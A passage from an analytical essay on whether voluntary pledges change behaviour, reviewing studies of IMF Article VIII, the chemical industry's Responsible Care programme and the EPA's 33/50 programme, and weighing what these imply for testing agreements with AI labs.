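Matching can't remove a hidden difference either. It also leaves out signers that have no close match, and these were probably often the countries von Stein worried about, those that had changed before they signed. In one of the matched samples, about two-thirds of the signers still had restrictions the year before they signed, so most of the early changers must have been left out. The 24 points therefore apply to countries that still had a lot to change.

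Article VIII probably constrained governments a little in the first year or two after they lifted their restrictions, but much of the raw difference between signers and non-signers had other causes. In a later review, Simmons wrote that almost all studies of treaties face this problem and that the methods for dealing with it are "highly imperfect".

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Companies are easier to study than treaties in one respect, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions every year since 1987, whether or not they joined an industry programme. King and Lenox used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to study Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched in 1989.

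The industry badly needed better publicity. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste continuously but set no targets for emissions, and a company could meet the waste requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies chose their own goals, as the labs later did in their safety frameworks.

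King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. To measure pollution, they:

1. weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol;
2. added up each facility's weighted emissions for the year;
3. predicted what a facility of that size, in that branch of the industry, would emit in that year;
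4. subtracted the prediction from the actual figure, so that a positive score meant a facility was dirtier than its peers;
5. averaged these scores across each company, giving larger facilities more weight.

King and Lenox then compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next. One version of the analysis adjusted for size, visibility and earlier emissions, and another also adjusted for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies. They found no evidence that members improved faster.

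The result is more striking because members tended to be large, well known and dirtier than others in their branch of the industry. Dirty companies usually have the cheapest improvements still to make, so one might expect them to improve faster even without a programme. King and Lenox suggested that some companies may instead have used membership to hide poor performance, because outsiders could no longer tell a careful company from a careless one by how it responded to criticism.

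The codes covered some matters that the study's emissions data couldn't show, such as preparing for accidents. Members also had to help their suppliers and customers improve, and if that worked, it would have narrowed the difference between members and non-members and hidden a real effect.

Enforcement was weak. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no one for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limited what it could do, since rivals who agree to punish one another may be acting as a cartel. King and Lenox contrasted this with the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, which twice gave the government regulator its own assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

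The industry later changed the programme. A spokesman quoted in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. If so, an outside evaluation changed the programme more than the original pledge had changed its members.

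### The disagreement over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join the voluntary 33/50 programme. It was named for its goals of cutting releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. Unlike Responsible Care, it had numerical targets. But it measured the cuts from 1988, three years before it began, so part of any reduction had happened before a company could join.

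Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical companies joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future legal liability and the cost of compulsory rules. They also found that participants reduced their releases by more than non-participants, even after correcting for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

Later studies cast doubt on this. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out two chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because federal law was already phasing them out. Without them, she found that the programme had not reduced emissions in several important industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) also questioned whether joining had caused the reductions. (This is Neha Khanna, a different economist from Madhu Khanna, who worked on the 1999 study.)

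By 2012, economists had studied the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme for more than a decade, using emissions data that hundreds of companies were required to report, but had not settled whether it worked. Madhu Khanna was still working on the question that year, when she and a colleague published *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*.

### When signing went with real change

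According to King's essay for Tuck, the more successful industry programmes face outside pressure, from campaigners or from the threat of regulation. They often use third parties to check compliance, and they have a forum where members can revise the rules.

The evidence for these conditions is weaker than the evidence on any single programme. Responsible Care had no real sanctions and no visible effect, but one failure can't show that sanctions would have fixed it. The nuclear industry had stronger enforcement, but it also had a powerful regulator and differed from the chemical industry in many other ways.

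Article VIII suggests that sanctions don't have to be formal. The IMF rarely punished governments, but those that broke their promise risked losing investors' confidence. Investors could react because the promise was clear and the IMF published data on which countries had restrictions. Outside verification may therefore matter more than a written penalty, since customers and investors can punish a broken promise only if they learn of it.

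The threat of regulation is the hardest condition to test. Khanna and Damon found that it encouraged companies to join 33/50, but a company can join because of a threat and then do very little. A threat to regulate a whole industry also puts pressure on companies that stay out, so comparing members with non-members can miss its effect. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the EPA described 33/50 as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for staying out nor leniency for joining.

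### What may not carry over to AI labs

Emissions data made the research on chemical companies possible, and AI has no equivalent. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) relied on compulsory reports because companies that disclose voluntarily tend to choose what makes them look good. They cited research suggesting that the greenhouse gas reductions companies reported to the government might be just greenwash. Most of what outsiders know about how AI models are tested comes from voluntary disclosure by labs and governments. The incident and risk reports that the EU and California now require could eventually provide better data, but only if researchers can see them.

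The statistical methods also need far more signers than an agreement with AI labs would have. Simmons and Hopkins started with 66 signers and could not find a close match for about a third of them. With half a dozen labs, there may be no good match for any of them.

Selection may also work in the opposite direction for AI labs. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier chemical companies, which had the most to gain from looking respectable. The first American testing agreements attracted OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already unusually open to outside testing. Comparing labs that signed with labs that didn't is therefore more likely to overstate an agreement's effect than the same comparison of chemical companies was. The White House accord of September 2026 is different, because its signers include xAI, which has a poor record of keeping its safety promises.

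The case for sanctions might be weaker for a small group. In an industry of 1,500 companies, each can hope that nobody will notice it doing nothing. Economic theory suggests that a small group can more easily provide a shared benefit without penalties, because one or two members may value it enough to provide most of it themselves. A leading lab might accept the burden of outside testing because a disaster at any lab would damage them all. But the labs are also racing one another, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it didn't trust its rivals to do the same. Being few probably helps the labs keep easy promises more than demanding ones, which fits the argument about depth.

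Reputation is also likely to work less well for labs than it did for IMF members. Traders knew at once that a country had imposed restrictions because they couldn't get dollars, but customers using a new AI model can't tell whether government testers had it for three weeks or three days.

None of these studies dealt with a powerful government asking signers to stop cooperating with someone else, as the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cooperating with Britain. The IMF wanted its members to comply, and the EPA wanted companies to cut pollution.

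When the effect occurred in Simmons's study may be more relevant to labs. Article VIII had the most effect just after a country lifted its restrictions, when it could still easily have restored them, and almost none once openness was routine. If labs behave similarly, a testing agreement would most affect a lab that has only recently begun to share its models, and would have very little effect on one that has shared them for years.
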